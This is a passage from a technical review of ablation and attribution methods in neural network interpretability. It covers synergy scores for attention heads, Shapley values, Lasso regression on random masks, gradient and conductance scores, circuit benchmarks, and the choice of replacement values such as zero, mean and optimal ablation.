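| The synergistic heads do more damage than layer-matched random heads | The score helps to find important heads within a layer |
| Both do equal damage, and more than ordinary random heads | The layers, or the number of heads lost from each, explain the result |
| The layer-matched random heads do more damage | Within a layer, the score favours less important heads |

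It is unclear which way depth biases the published comparison. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted whole layers and swapped adjacent ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and interventions in the early and final layers did the most damage. If single heads follow the same pattern, removing a random set should do more harm than removing a set from the middle layers. Depth would then have made the effect of synergy look smaller than it is.

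But ablating the synergistic set also removes more heads from each affected layer than ablating a random set does. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the top 25% is 256 heads. If they all came from eight middle layers, ablating them would remove every head in those layers. Ablating a random 25% would leave about 24 heads working in every layer, and these might make up for the missing ones.

The choice of task also matters. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* reports that mathematical reasoning depends on a few critical layers, whose removal lowers accuracy by as much as 80% but affects factual recall less. If some of those layers are in the middle of the model, disrupting many heads there would hurt performance on MATH regardless of how synergistic those heads are.

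Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers could remove middle layers with little loss of performance because the tests were too simple to need the integration of information that those layers perform. This is plausible for MATH, but the paper's divergence prompts included tasks as simple as correcting "He go to school every day". A breakdown by category would show whether ablating synergistic heads affects the harder prompts more, but the paper does not give one.

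A layer-matched control can be hard to construct when the set under test is large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B destroyed 97.1% of the ability under study. Ablating the same number of other heads without matching layers destroyed only 2.9%, while ablating a layer-matched set destroyed 90.5%. However, the original group contained more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so the layer-matched set had to include 222 of the same heads. The damage from ablating the layer-matched set could come from those shared heads or from the layers they are in.

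Ranking heads within each layer avoids the overlap. An experimenter could ablate the more synergistic half of the heads in every layer, then restore them and ablate the other half. The two sets would share no heads, and within each layer they would be the same size.

Any random control also needs enough draws. In a preliminary test with a 7-billion-parameter model, *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ablated three random early-layer heads, one at a time, and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Ablating two of the heads changed accuracy by less than two points, but ablating the third lowered it by 45.4 points. The paper draws no conclusion about the head it was studying and calls for 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers. It also recommends checking whether the ablated model still formats its answers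 correctly, because a model that doesn't may score zero even if its reasoning is intact.

### Composition-oriented and preservation-oriented heads

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, used almost the same measure but tested it on GSM8K and also ablated in the opposite order. They called persistent synergy "composition" and persistent redundancy "preservation", and subtracted one average from the other without converting them to ranks. They computed the scores from the norms of head outputs recorded while each model answered ten GSM8K questions.

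They then ablated heads with the most composition-oriented first, the most preservation-oriented first, or in random order. To remove a head, they zeroed the weights that carry its output into the rest of the model, which has the same effect as setting the output to zero. They tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families.

Accuracy fell most when the composition-oriented heads were ablated first, less when the order was random, and least when the preservation-oriented heads were ablated first. The paper plots these results as curves, without a table of accuracies. Its appendix describes the gap between the two ranked orders as consistent across models, but composition-first ablation as only "typically" worse than random.

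The experiment excluded the first and last layers of each model, so heads in those layers can't explain the differences between the curves. This only partly controls for depth, because among the remaining layers, the composition-first order still tends to ablate middle-layer heads first, while the preservation-first order tends to start with the outer layers.

Another of the team's experiments makes depth a more plausible alternative explanation. They skipped one whole layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed, relative to their normal size. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. This test doesn't use the scores of individual heads. If the middle layers are more important as a whole, an ablation order that starts there could do more damage even if the scores don't show which heads within a layer matter.

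Zhang and colleagues report the same general ordering of the curves for Llama-3.1-8B, but that result is harder to explain this way. Composition-oriented and preservation-oriented heads alternate more across that model's intermediate layers, so the two orders differ less in depth. A layer-matched control would still be useful, because neighbouring layers can differ in importance.

Because the two papers agree, the result is less likely to be peculiar to one benchmark or one way of removing heads. Their agreement does not rule out depth as the explanation, because both use the same type of score and neither matches layers.

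### What pairwise scores leave out

Riedl and Rosas argue that information decomposition can make claims about emergence precise. They count a system's behaviour as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They cite the language-model study, which Rosas co-authored, as an application and describe the synergistic core as "causally necessary for capabilities that demand integration". This claim is stronger than the ablations support, since they do not separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. The head scores also do not meet the criterion for emergence, because they measure information about the heads' next norms, not about a task outcome.

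Riedl and Rosas are more cautious about the pairwise estimates, noting that they measure how many synergistic interactions a head has with single partners, not synergy among larger groups. Suppose a target is 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1. The three bits together determine the target, but any two reveal nothing about it, so every pairwise score is zero even though losing any one bit destroys all the information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and add that their analysis may miss interactions between heads and the neurons in other parts of each layer.

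Two heads may also look synergistic when a third provides the same information on its own, as with small samples of neurons from a wide layer. Ablating the pair would then do no harm if the model could use the third head instead. Decomposing triplets, which Riedl and Rosas list among the practical options, would catch both this case and the three-bit one. A model with 1,000 heads has about 166 million triplets, so an experimenter would probably have to sample them or study a smaller group of heads.

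## Shapley values and gradient scores compared with ablation

Pairwise synergy scores miss any effect that takes three or more units to produce. Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2020, covers groups of every size using only random-order ablation. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the random-order curve when that unit is removed, taken over many orders. Neuron Shapley is therefore an attribution method, meaning one that scores each unit for its contribution to an output. It takes a great many runs of the network, so researchers have looked for scores that need less computation. They usually judge these by how well they predict the damage from ablation.

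### From random orders to Shapley values

The Shapley value φᵢ of unit i is the mean drop in performance when the experimenter ablates i, taken over all n! orders in which the n units can be ablated. In each order, S is the set of s units that remain on after the experimenter ablates i, and ablating i lowers performance from v(S ∪ {i}) to v(S).

Many orders lead to the same S. The n − 1 − s units outside S come before i, in any of (n − 1 − s)! sequences, and the s units in S come after it, in any of s! sequences. The share of orders that lead to S is therefore s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!. This equals 1/[n × C(n − 1, s)], where C(n − 1, s) is the number of ways to choose s units from the n − 1 others. The mean drop is then

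φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, s)

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the formula that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

In the three-unit network, units 1 and 2 are duplicates and unit 3 is a weak detector. The six orders give these drops, in percentage points.

| Ablation order | Drop at unit 1 | Drop at unit 2 | Drop at unit 3 |
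|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean (Shapley value) | 23.3 | 23.3 | 3.3 |

Single-unit ablation gives all three units zero. The Shapley values add up to 50, because the drops in each row add up to 50 as the network goes from 100% to chance. In general, the values add up to v(N) − v(∅). (Ghorbani and Zou write the total as v(N), which is exact only if the fully ablated network scores zero.) Shapley's formula is the only way to divide this total that gives nothing to a unit that never makes a difference, gives equal amounts to interchangeable units, and, when performance is a sum of several measures, gives each unit the sum of its values for those measures.

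The formula also works in the three-bit case, where pairwise scores fail. If accuracy is 100% with all three units and 50% with any fewer, removing the first unit causes the whole 50-point loss. Each unit is removed first in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 16.7 points.

Ablating unit 1 alone from the intact network loses no points, even though the unit's Shapley value is 23.3. A unit with no duplicate that added 23.3 points in every combination would have the same Shapley value, but ablating it would lose 23.3 points. The Shapley value therefore shows that a unit contributes something, but not whether the network has another unit that can replace it.

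### Sampling the orders

Inception-v3 has far too many filters for an exact calculation. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values as follows.

1. Draw a random order, ablate the filters one by one, and record each drop. A filter's estimate is the running mean of its drops.
2. Stop when accuracy falls below a threshold, and count the remaining drops as zero. Removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to break Inception-v3, so this skips more than 90% of each order.
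3. Keep a confidence interval for every filter. In later orders, measure only the filters whose interval still contains the 100th-largest estimate, since the others are already clearly inside or outside the top 100.

The third step borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machines without wasting plays on bad ones. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this step needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the two methods' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988. The calculation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same bandit approach.

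Because the network fails so early, a filter can contribute to its Shapley value only in orders where it comes near the front. The values for Inception-v3 therefore mostly measure what a filter adds to a network that is at least 90% intact, so they are more relevant to the working network than the general formula might suggest.

Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to chance. More of the top 100 filters were in early layers than in late ones, so Ghorbani and Zou's comparison with random filters needed a layer-matched control. They also calculated values for single classes, measuring performance as the share of that class's images that the network recognised, and left out the filters most important to overall accuracy. For carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the top 40 filters badly damaged recognition of the class but left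 overall accuracy largely intact. Removing filters in order of Shapley value did more damage than ranking them by the size of their weights, the size of their output, or the drop in performance from ablating each one alone. The comparison used only 25 test images per class, so a single image changes the result by four percentage points.

### The lesion version

Neuroscientists used Shapley values this way well before 2020. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) questioned whether single lesions are adequate even for simple neural systems. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) then proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which calculates each element's Shapley value from experiments that damage several elements at once.

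Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tried the method on a small network they had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. When they silenced neurons one at a time, two input neurons appeared to matter most, and neuron 0 appeared to matter very little. When they estimated Shapley values from 1,000 sampled orders, neuron 0 had the highest value.

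They also cut connections one at a time. Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did the most damage, even though silencing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections did no measurable harm. One possible reason is that a neuron without its self-connection keeps sending faulty signals, while a silenced neuron sends none.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results, but that depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. A single lesion correctly shows that the intact network loses almost nothing without neuron 0, but it cannot measure how much the neuron contributes across all the damaged versions of the network.

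### Regression on random masks

A cheaper approach is to ablate many random sets of units, record performance each time, and fit a regression that predicts performance from which units were off. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, applied this to attention heads, using the model

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

Each row of Φ is a mask, with a 1 for every head that is off and a 0 for every head that is on. The vector y contains the measured accuracies, and x contains the estimated effect of ablating each head. They fitted x with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. A few hundred masks can then be enough to estimate a thousand coefficients, if only a few heads matter and the effects of ablating them roughly add up.

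Bair and colleagues used the method to find which of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B are needed for the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. They then ablated the top five heads from each ranking by zeroing their outputs. The greedy method in the table ablates each head in turn, leaves the most damaging one ablated, and repeats the search until it has five.

| Ranking method | Evaluations of the model | Fall in GSM8K accuracy (points) |
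|---|---|---|
| Greedy ablation | 5,120 | 55.4 |
| Single-head ablation | 1,024 | 47.9 |
| Regression, 100 masks (mean of three runs) | 100 | 40.6 |
| Regression, 300 masks (mean of three runs) | 300 | 52.4 |

Removing the heads chosen by the regression did about as much damage as removing those chosen by single-head ablation. The regression took a fraction of the compute, but it often chose different heads. With 300 masks, it recovered on average two-thirds of single-head ablation's top two heads, 53% of its top five and 27% of its top ten. Two heads account for most of the damage in this model, so rankings can differ on nearly all the others and still produce similar curves.

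The additive model treats interactions between heads as noise, so how it handles redundancy depends on the share of units each mask ablates. Suppose an experimenter applies it to the three-unit network, with no penalty and enough masks to estimate the coefficients exactly. Ablating unit 1 lowers accuracy only if unit 2 is also off. If each mask ablates 5% of units, unit 2 is rarely off, and unit 1's coefficient is a loss of only 2.0 points. If each mask ablates half of the units, the loss is 22.5 points. Averaging over every ablation rate from 0 to 1 gives 23.3 points, the Shapley value. Masks that ablate few units therefore give results close to those of single-unit ablation, and they also miss units that have duplicates.

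In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how one copy of the language model Qwen3-4B can pass another copy its cache (the keys and values that its attention layers store for the text they have read) instead of a written message. To rank the sender's 1,152 heads, they used 200 masks that each zeroed about 5% of the heads, measured accuracy on 100 questions per mask, and fitted a Lasso to the results. Each head is off in about ten masks, but a given pair is off together in only 0.5 masks on average, so the data give little evidence of whether two heads duplicate each other.

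They then added up the coefficients of every four heads that share the same keys and values, which gave scores for 288 parts of the cache. When they kept the best 50 parts and zeroed the rest, GSM8K accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 60.5% for 50 random parts. With only ten parts kept, the ranking made no difference (88.3% against 88.4%). In both tests the receiving copy could also read the question, so it did not have to rely on the cache, and a half-intact cache may have hurt its accuracy more than a nearly empty one. Chen and colleagues warn that 200 measurements are few for 1,152 coefficients. Many of the coefficients are zero or close to it, so the order below the top of the ranking can depend on how ties are broken.

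ProxySPEX, a related method, estimates interactions as well as separate effects. Bair and colleagues gave it 500 evaluations, a tenth of the budget in its original paper, and let it search only 96 heads in three layers. Ablating its top five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.9 points. In the same comparison, ablating the heads chosen by their own regression lowered it by 41.1 points, with 300 evaluations over the whole model. Modelling interactions brought no clear benefit on this task, but the small budget makes this a weak test of ProxySPEX.

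### Gradients and saturation

Gradients are cheaper still, because they need no ablation at all. Suppose a unit's output on some input is a, and the replacement value is a₀. If performance changed in a straight line between the two, then

v(N) − v(N∖{i}) ≈ (a − a₀) × ∂v/∂a

The derivative ∂v/∂a is the slope of performance as the unit's output changes. When the replacement value is zero, the estimate is activation times gradient. One forward pass and one backward pass, as in training, give this estimate for every unit at once. The estimate requires a smooth measure of performance, such as loss, rather than accuracy, which changes in jumps. Mozer and Smolensky's relevance estimate of the late 1980s uses the same idea.

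The estimate fails when the unit's effect has levelled off, which is called saturation. Suppose a later unit outputs the smaller of a and 1, and performance equals that output. If a is 0.5, the slope is 1, so the estimate is 0.5, and ablating the unit lowers performance by 0.5. If a is 3, a small change in a has no effect, so the slope and the estimate are both 0, even though ablating the unit lowers performance from 1 to 0.

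Integrated gradients, a method for scoring a network's inputs, deals with saturation by averaging the slope along a path. The path starts at a baseline input, such as a black image, and ends at the real one. Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed in 2018, extends this to hidden units. As the input moves along the path, the method multiplies each small change in the unit's output by the slope at that point and adds up the results:

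conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂v/∂a)(da/dt) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the saturated example, suppose a rises from 0 to 3 along the path. The slope is 1 until a reaches 1, then 0, so the conductance is 1, which equals the damage from ablation.

Conductance and ablation may not agree, because conductance changes the whole input, so all the units change together, while ablation changes one unit and keeps the input fixed. Ghorbani and Zou compared conductance with Shapley values on several tasks.

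| Test | Shapley values | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed before Inception-v3 is reduced to guessing | 30 | About 60 |
| Carousels recognised after removing the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Carousels recognised after removing the top 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy of a face classifier after removing harmful filters (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on normal images after removing the filters that an adversarial attack exploits (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

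The face classifier predicted gender, and its accuracy varied a great deal with gender and skin colour. A filter that lowers accuracy has a negative Shapley value, and removing the most negative ones raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. When the researchers used conductance to choose filters, they removed 105 and got a smaller overall gain in accuracy. Conductance was hardly faster to compute, taking 19 hours on the same 100 machines for Inception-v3, because they calculated it filter by filter with 50 steps along each path.

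### Attention heads ranked by gradient

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used a gradient score to decide the order in which to ablate attention heads. They multiplied each head's output by a switch, ξ, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is off. A head's importance is the average steepness of the loss with respect to its switch:

I = mean over examples of |∂L/∂ξ|

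By the chain rule, this equals the absolute value of activation times gradient. Taking the absolute value prevents cancellation when a head helps on some examples and hurts on others. If switching off a head would raise the loss by 0.2 on one example and lower it by 0.2 on another, the signed average is zero, but the score is 0.2. They also rescaled the scores within each layer.

They tested a translation model and BERT, an early transformer with 144 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They zeroed 10% of the heads at each step, starting with the lowest scores, and could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable drop in performance. Performance fell sharply when they removed more.

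They repeated the experiment with heads ranked by measured single-head ablation. The gradient ranking was faster to compute and gave better results, which is odd because it only approximates the measurement. Noise in the measurements may be part of the reason. In one group of 96 heads in the translation model, ablating a single head changed translation quality significantly for only eight heads, and for four of those it improved quality. Ranking the other 88 by their measured effects would mostly sort random variation. Redundancy between heads, which single-head ablation misses, is another possible reason. The paper tests neither explanation. It also doesn't plot a random ranking, so the curves don't show how much better than chance either ranking is.

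A head's location also mattered. The translation model has attention heads that read the source sentence, heads that read the translation so far, and heads that connect the two. Translation collapsed when Michel and colleagues removed more than 60% of the connecting heads, but the model still produced reasonable translations after losing 80% of either other kind. A ranking that pools the three kinds could look good only because it spares the connecting heads, much as a whole-network ranking can look bad because it empties one layer.

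### Where the scores agree and differ

The table below compares the methods on the capped example. The saturated unit outputs 3 to a later unit that passes on at most 1. In the duplicate case, two units each output 1, and the later unit passes on their sum, capped at 1. Replacement values and baselines are zero, and n is the number of units.

| Method | Saturated unit | Each of two duplicates | Typical cost |
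|---|---|---|---|
| Single-unit ablation | 1 | 0 | n + 1 evaluations |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.5 | Thousands of random orders |
| Regression, 5% of units off per mask | 1 | 0.05 | Hundreds of evaluations |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | One forward and backward pass per example |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.5 | About 50 forward and backward passes per example |

Activation times gradient agrees with single-unit ablation on the duplicate units, because both measure the effect of changing one unit while the other stays fixed. Shapley values and conductance divide the credit between the duplicates, because both include states where the other duplicate is off or nearly off.

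Some scores leave out part of what ablation measures. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, ranked the parts of Llama 3.1 8B by how much each adds directly to the final scores for the answer options. They note that this leaves out a part's influence on later layers. On their multiple-choice test of medical terms, the strongest parts were in the upper half of the model and the early layers scored almost nothing. Bair and colleagues, however, found that ablating one head in the second layer of the same model lowered accuracy by 81 points on maths and by 38 on general benchmarks. The tasks differ, but ablating such an early head could do a lot of damage even if the head contributes little directly to the answer.

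The broadest comparison comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a task in a language model. Each method ranks the connections, and the benchmark keeps the top-ranked share and gives everything outside it the values from an altered input. This is a test of sufficiency, scored by faithfulness:

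f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how much more weight the model gives the right answer than the one that fits the altered input, C is the circuit and N is the whole model. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and derive two scores. The first is the area under the curve, which is larger for circuits that perform well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the whole model. A circuit that leaves out components that work against the right answer might reach f = 1.2, which raises the first score but counts as an error of 0.2 in the second.

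Large circuits dominate both scores. If size is measured on a linear scale, as in the definitions, the circuit with half the connections carries 40% of the weight, while all the circuits with 5% or less together carry about 7%. Being especially good at finding tiny circuits would therefore improve a method's scores only slightly.

Attribution methods and mask optimisation, which trains on/off switches to pick out the circuit, did best on this track. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that the two best attribution methods were edge attribution patching and a version that uses integrated gradients. The first is the gradient estimate above, with the value from the altered input as a₀. The second averages gradients at several points between the two inputs. With one point, it uses the gradient at the altered input instead of the original. In the saturated example,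 with a = 3 and a₀ = 0, the gradient at the original input gives an estimate of 0 and the gradient at the altered input gives 3. The true effect is 1, so a single gradient can underestimate or overestimate it.

### The circularity of grading by ablation

All these tests evaluate attribution methods by intervening on the network, so they favour whichever method best imitates the intervention. Suppose an experimenter tries every possible set of five heads and picks the one whose removal does the most damage. No attribution method can beat that choice on a test that removes five heads, even if it is right about the network in other ways. Greedy ablation approximates this search with less computation, which helps to explain why it did the most damage in Bair and colleagues' comparison.

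The same concern applies to the comparison between Shapley values and conductance. Ghorbani and Zou calculated the Shapley values by ablating filters and then graded both methods by ablating filters. Their results are good evidence that Shapley values predict the effect of ablation better, but weaker evidence that conductance mismeasures what filters contribute in the intact network. The concern also applies to MIB, which grades circuits by swapping in values from an altered input, because edge attribution patching approximates that same swap.

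These tests are still informative, because saturation or redundancy could easily stop scores for individual units, often calculated on different data, from predicting the effect of replacing many units together. However, the choice of control can make a method look better than it is. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing the heads with the highest scores does far more damage than zeroing heads with scores near zero. That comparison shows that the scores carry some information, but not how much better they are than a random choice.

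One way to avoid this circularity is to test the ranking with a second kind of intervention. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* for the inputs of models that predict outcomes for intensive care patients. They removed the top-scored measurements in three ways: deleting them, replacing them with the median across patients, and replacing them with the same patient's nearest value in time. If a scoring method does best under all three, its advantage isn't just due to its similarity to one of them. The same design would work for hidden units.

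They also checked whether the top-scored measurements were rated as severe on a standard scale of organ failure. This check involves no ablation, but the scale describes how ill the patient is, not what the model uses. If a model relied on the wrong measurements, scores that correctly identified them would do badly on this check.

A better check is to test a method on a model whose circuit is already known. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to carry out a task through a circuit they had specified, so they could test directly whether a method ranks the circuit's connections above the rest. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

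For ordinary language models, researchers have at best partial answers. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues found that one head in Llama 3.1 8B tends to attend to the first number in a sum and another attends to the second. Bair and colleagues' regression picked out both heads from accuracy alone.

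## What value to put in place of an ablated unit

Most of the experiments so far set an ablated unit's output to zero. Zero is convenient, but the unit may never have output zero during training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using the constant that does the least damage instead. In their test on a language model, ablating a typical component this way did about a ninth as much damage as zero ablation.

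### Five replacement values

Let A(x) be a unit's output on input x, M(x) the intact model's prediction, and M(x, a) the prediction when the experimenter holds the unit at the value a.

Zero ablation sets the replacement value a to 0, mean ablation sets it to the average of A(x), and resample ablation sets it to A(x′), where x′ is another input chosen at random.

- Noising adds random noise to A(x). Some of the original signal survives, so Li and Janson class it as only a partial ablation.
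- Optimal ablation sets a to the constant a* that keeps the predictions closest, on average, to those of the intact model:

a* = argmin_a E_x [L(M(x, a), M(x))]

The loss L measures how far apart the two predictions are. For language models, Li and Janson use the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of output probabilities. Because a* has no direct formula, they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Mueller and colleagues also start from the mean in their benchmark, but they minimise the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task, which favours correct answers over matching the intact model.

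For example, suppose a unit always outputs about 5, with tiny variations unrelated to the input. A later unit adds this output to the evidence from the rest of the network and subtracts 5. The network answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The evidence is +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, so the intact network is always right. Setting the first unit to zero changes the totals to −3 and −7, so the network answers "dog" every time. Setting it to its mean of 5 keeps the totals at +2 and −2, so no answer changes. Zero ablation therefore makes the unit look essential, even though the unit carries no information about the input.

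The mean can also fail badly. Suppose another unit outputs 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest, and the network's answer depends on whether this output is above 0.5. The unit's mean is 1, so mean ablation gives the wrong answer on the 90% of images where the unit would have output 0. The table shows how many answers change in each case, assuming cats and dogs are equally common in the first case.

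| Replacement value | Unit always near 5 | Unit at 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 10% |
| Mean | 0% | 90% |
| Resampled | 0% | 18% |
| Best constant | 0% | 10% |

No constant does better than 10% for the second unit, because that unit does carry information. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant if the loss is squared distance and the prediction depends linearly on the unit's output. Here the dependence is not linear, because of the threshold at 0.5.

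### Lost information and misleading values

Li and Janson separate two sources of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit's output carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value. That value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other units and put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

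They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the model lost that information and responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

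Optimal ablation uses the best constant, so it causes as little spoofing as a constant can. If a replacement value ignores the current input, whether it is fixed or random, its expected loss is the average of the losses of the constants it might take. That average can't be lower than the lowest of those losses, so zero, the mean and a random resample all do at least as much damage as the best constant. All of these methods remove the same information, so any damage beyond that of the best constant is spoofing. Some spoofing may remain even with the best constant, because if a component always sends a strong, exact signal, there may be no value that later layers treat as "unknown".

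Optimal ablation is therefore the right choice for measuring how well the model could do without the unit's information, but an experimenter may want to know something else. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean and its variation around the mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In the first example above, zero ablation correctly shows that the network needs the constant 5 from somewhere. That matters to someone who plans to delete the unit, although they could replace the constant by adding 5 to the later unit's bias.

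### How far measured importance differs

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 blocks of neurons separately. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with the value it takes on the same prompt with different names.

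| Replacement value | Mean damage (divergence) | Optimal damage as a share of this damage, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

So for the median component, spoofing accounted for about two-thirds of the damage under mean ablation and almost nine-tenths under zero ablation. The ranking of components also changed, most under zero ablation.

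The last column is weaker evidence for optimal ablation than it may seem, because it uses another replacement method, counterfactual ablation, as the standard. Li and Janson chose that method because the two prompts share most of their words, which makes conflicts with the rest of the network less likely. But the replacement value still contains whatever the prompts have in common. Mean damage is also more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation as under optimal ablation, although the two methods give similar results for the median component, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

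Noise can make important and unimportant layers harder to tell apart. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson hid the subject of sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the original outputs of a few layers and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned. When they hid the subject with noise, restoring five attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20.2%. With a fitted constant, the maximum was 42.6%, and the average for a group of apparently unimportant middle layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. They fitted the constant separately for each part they restored, to bring the restored model as close as possible to the original. This partly explains the higher maximum, but not the lower values in the middle layers.

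### What changed in circuit discovery

Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, so the replacement value matters even more there. Li and Janson ran the same search algorithm with four replacement methods on two tasks, indirect object identification and "Greater-Than", in which the model completes sentences like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. On indirect object identification, circuits of 1,000 connections diverged from the full model 88% less with fitted constants than with resampled values, 62% less than with means, and 32% less than with counterfactual values.

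The first two differences are largely guaranteed, because for any given circuit the best constants can't do worse than means or random resamples. The comparison with counterfactual ablation is more informative, because counterfactual values depend on the prompt and so could have done better than any constant.

Other researchers had worked out circuits for both tasks by hand, and the choice of method also changed how good these circuits looked. With fitted constants, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less divergence than the manual one on indirect object identification and 42% less on Greater-Than. With the other methods, automated search found circuits that were smaller than the manual ones and had 84–85% less divergence on indirect object identification and 70–84% less on Greater-Than. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits probably contain the important components, and that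 the other methods made them look worse because of spoofing.

But fitted constants could also make a mediocre circuit look good by compensating for what it lacks. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Amjad and colleagues inferred that their CIFAR-10 networks had spare neurons, which is a reason for caution, although those networks were much smaller and did a different task.

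Good average performance can also hide differences in behaviour. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. With fitted constants, the manual circuit for indirect object identification matched GPT-2 small's answers on nearly every prompt the model got right, but on only 10.0% of those it got wrong. The circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors with means and 40.6% with values from altered prompts, though the altered-prompt values also reduced its agreement on the correct answers to 91.2%. The model rarely makes mistakes on this task, so failing to reproduce them adds little to the average divergence that the constants are fitted to minimise.

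### Zero and the mean in image classifiers

In GPT-2 small, mean ablation did less damage than zero ablation on average. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that cumulative ablation to the mean did significantly more damage than ablation to zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, so they used zero in all their other experiments. Amjad and colleagues also used zero, to keep their results comparable, but found that mean ablation did slightly less damage to their fully connected networks in a few cases.

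One possible explanation is how often the units are inactive. A ReLU unit that is off for most images resembles the second example above, in which zero is a normal output and the mean is not. Morcos and colleagues also calculated a separate mean for each position in a feature map, so an ablated map produced the same faint pattern for every image. In cumulative ablation, many such patterns would reach the next layer together. A sigmoid neuron never outputs exactly zero, so its mean may be less disruptive than zero. Amjad and colleagues tested both ReLU and sigmoid networks but don't say which were more robust to mean ablation.

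The two papers' networks also differed in other ways. Morcos and colleagues used convolutional networks, with batch normalisation by default. Neither paper tests any of these explanations. A direct test would train the same architecture with each activation function, with and without batch normalisation, and compare the zero-ablation and mean-ablation curves in each case.

A network trained with dropout has often received zeros from missing units during training, so zero ablation measures the effect of deleting a unit fairly accurately, as Li and Janson point out. However, retraining a network with dropout for this purpose produces a different network, probably with more redundancy than the one the experimenter wanted to study.

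### Activations the network never saw in training

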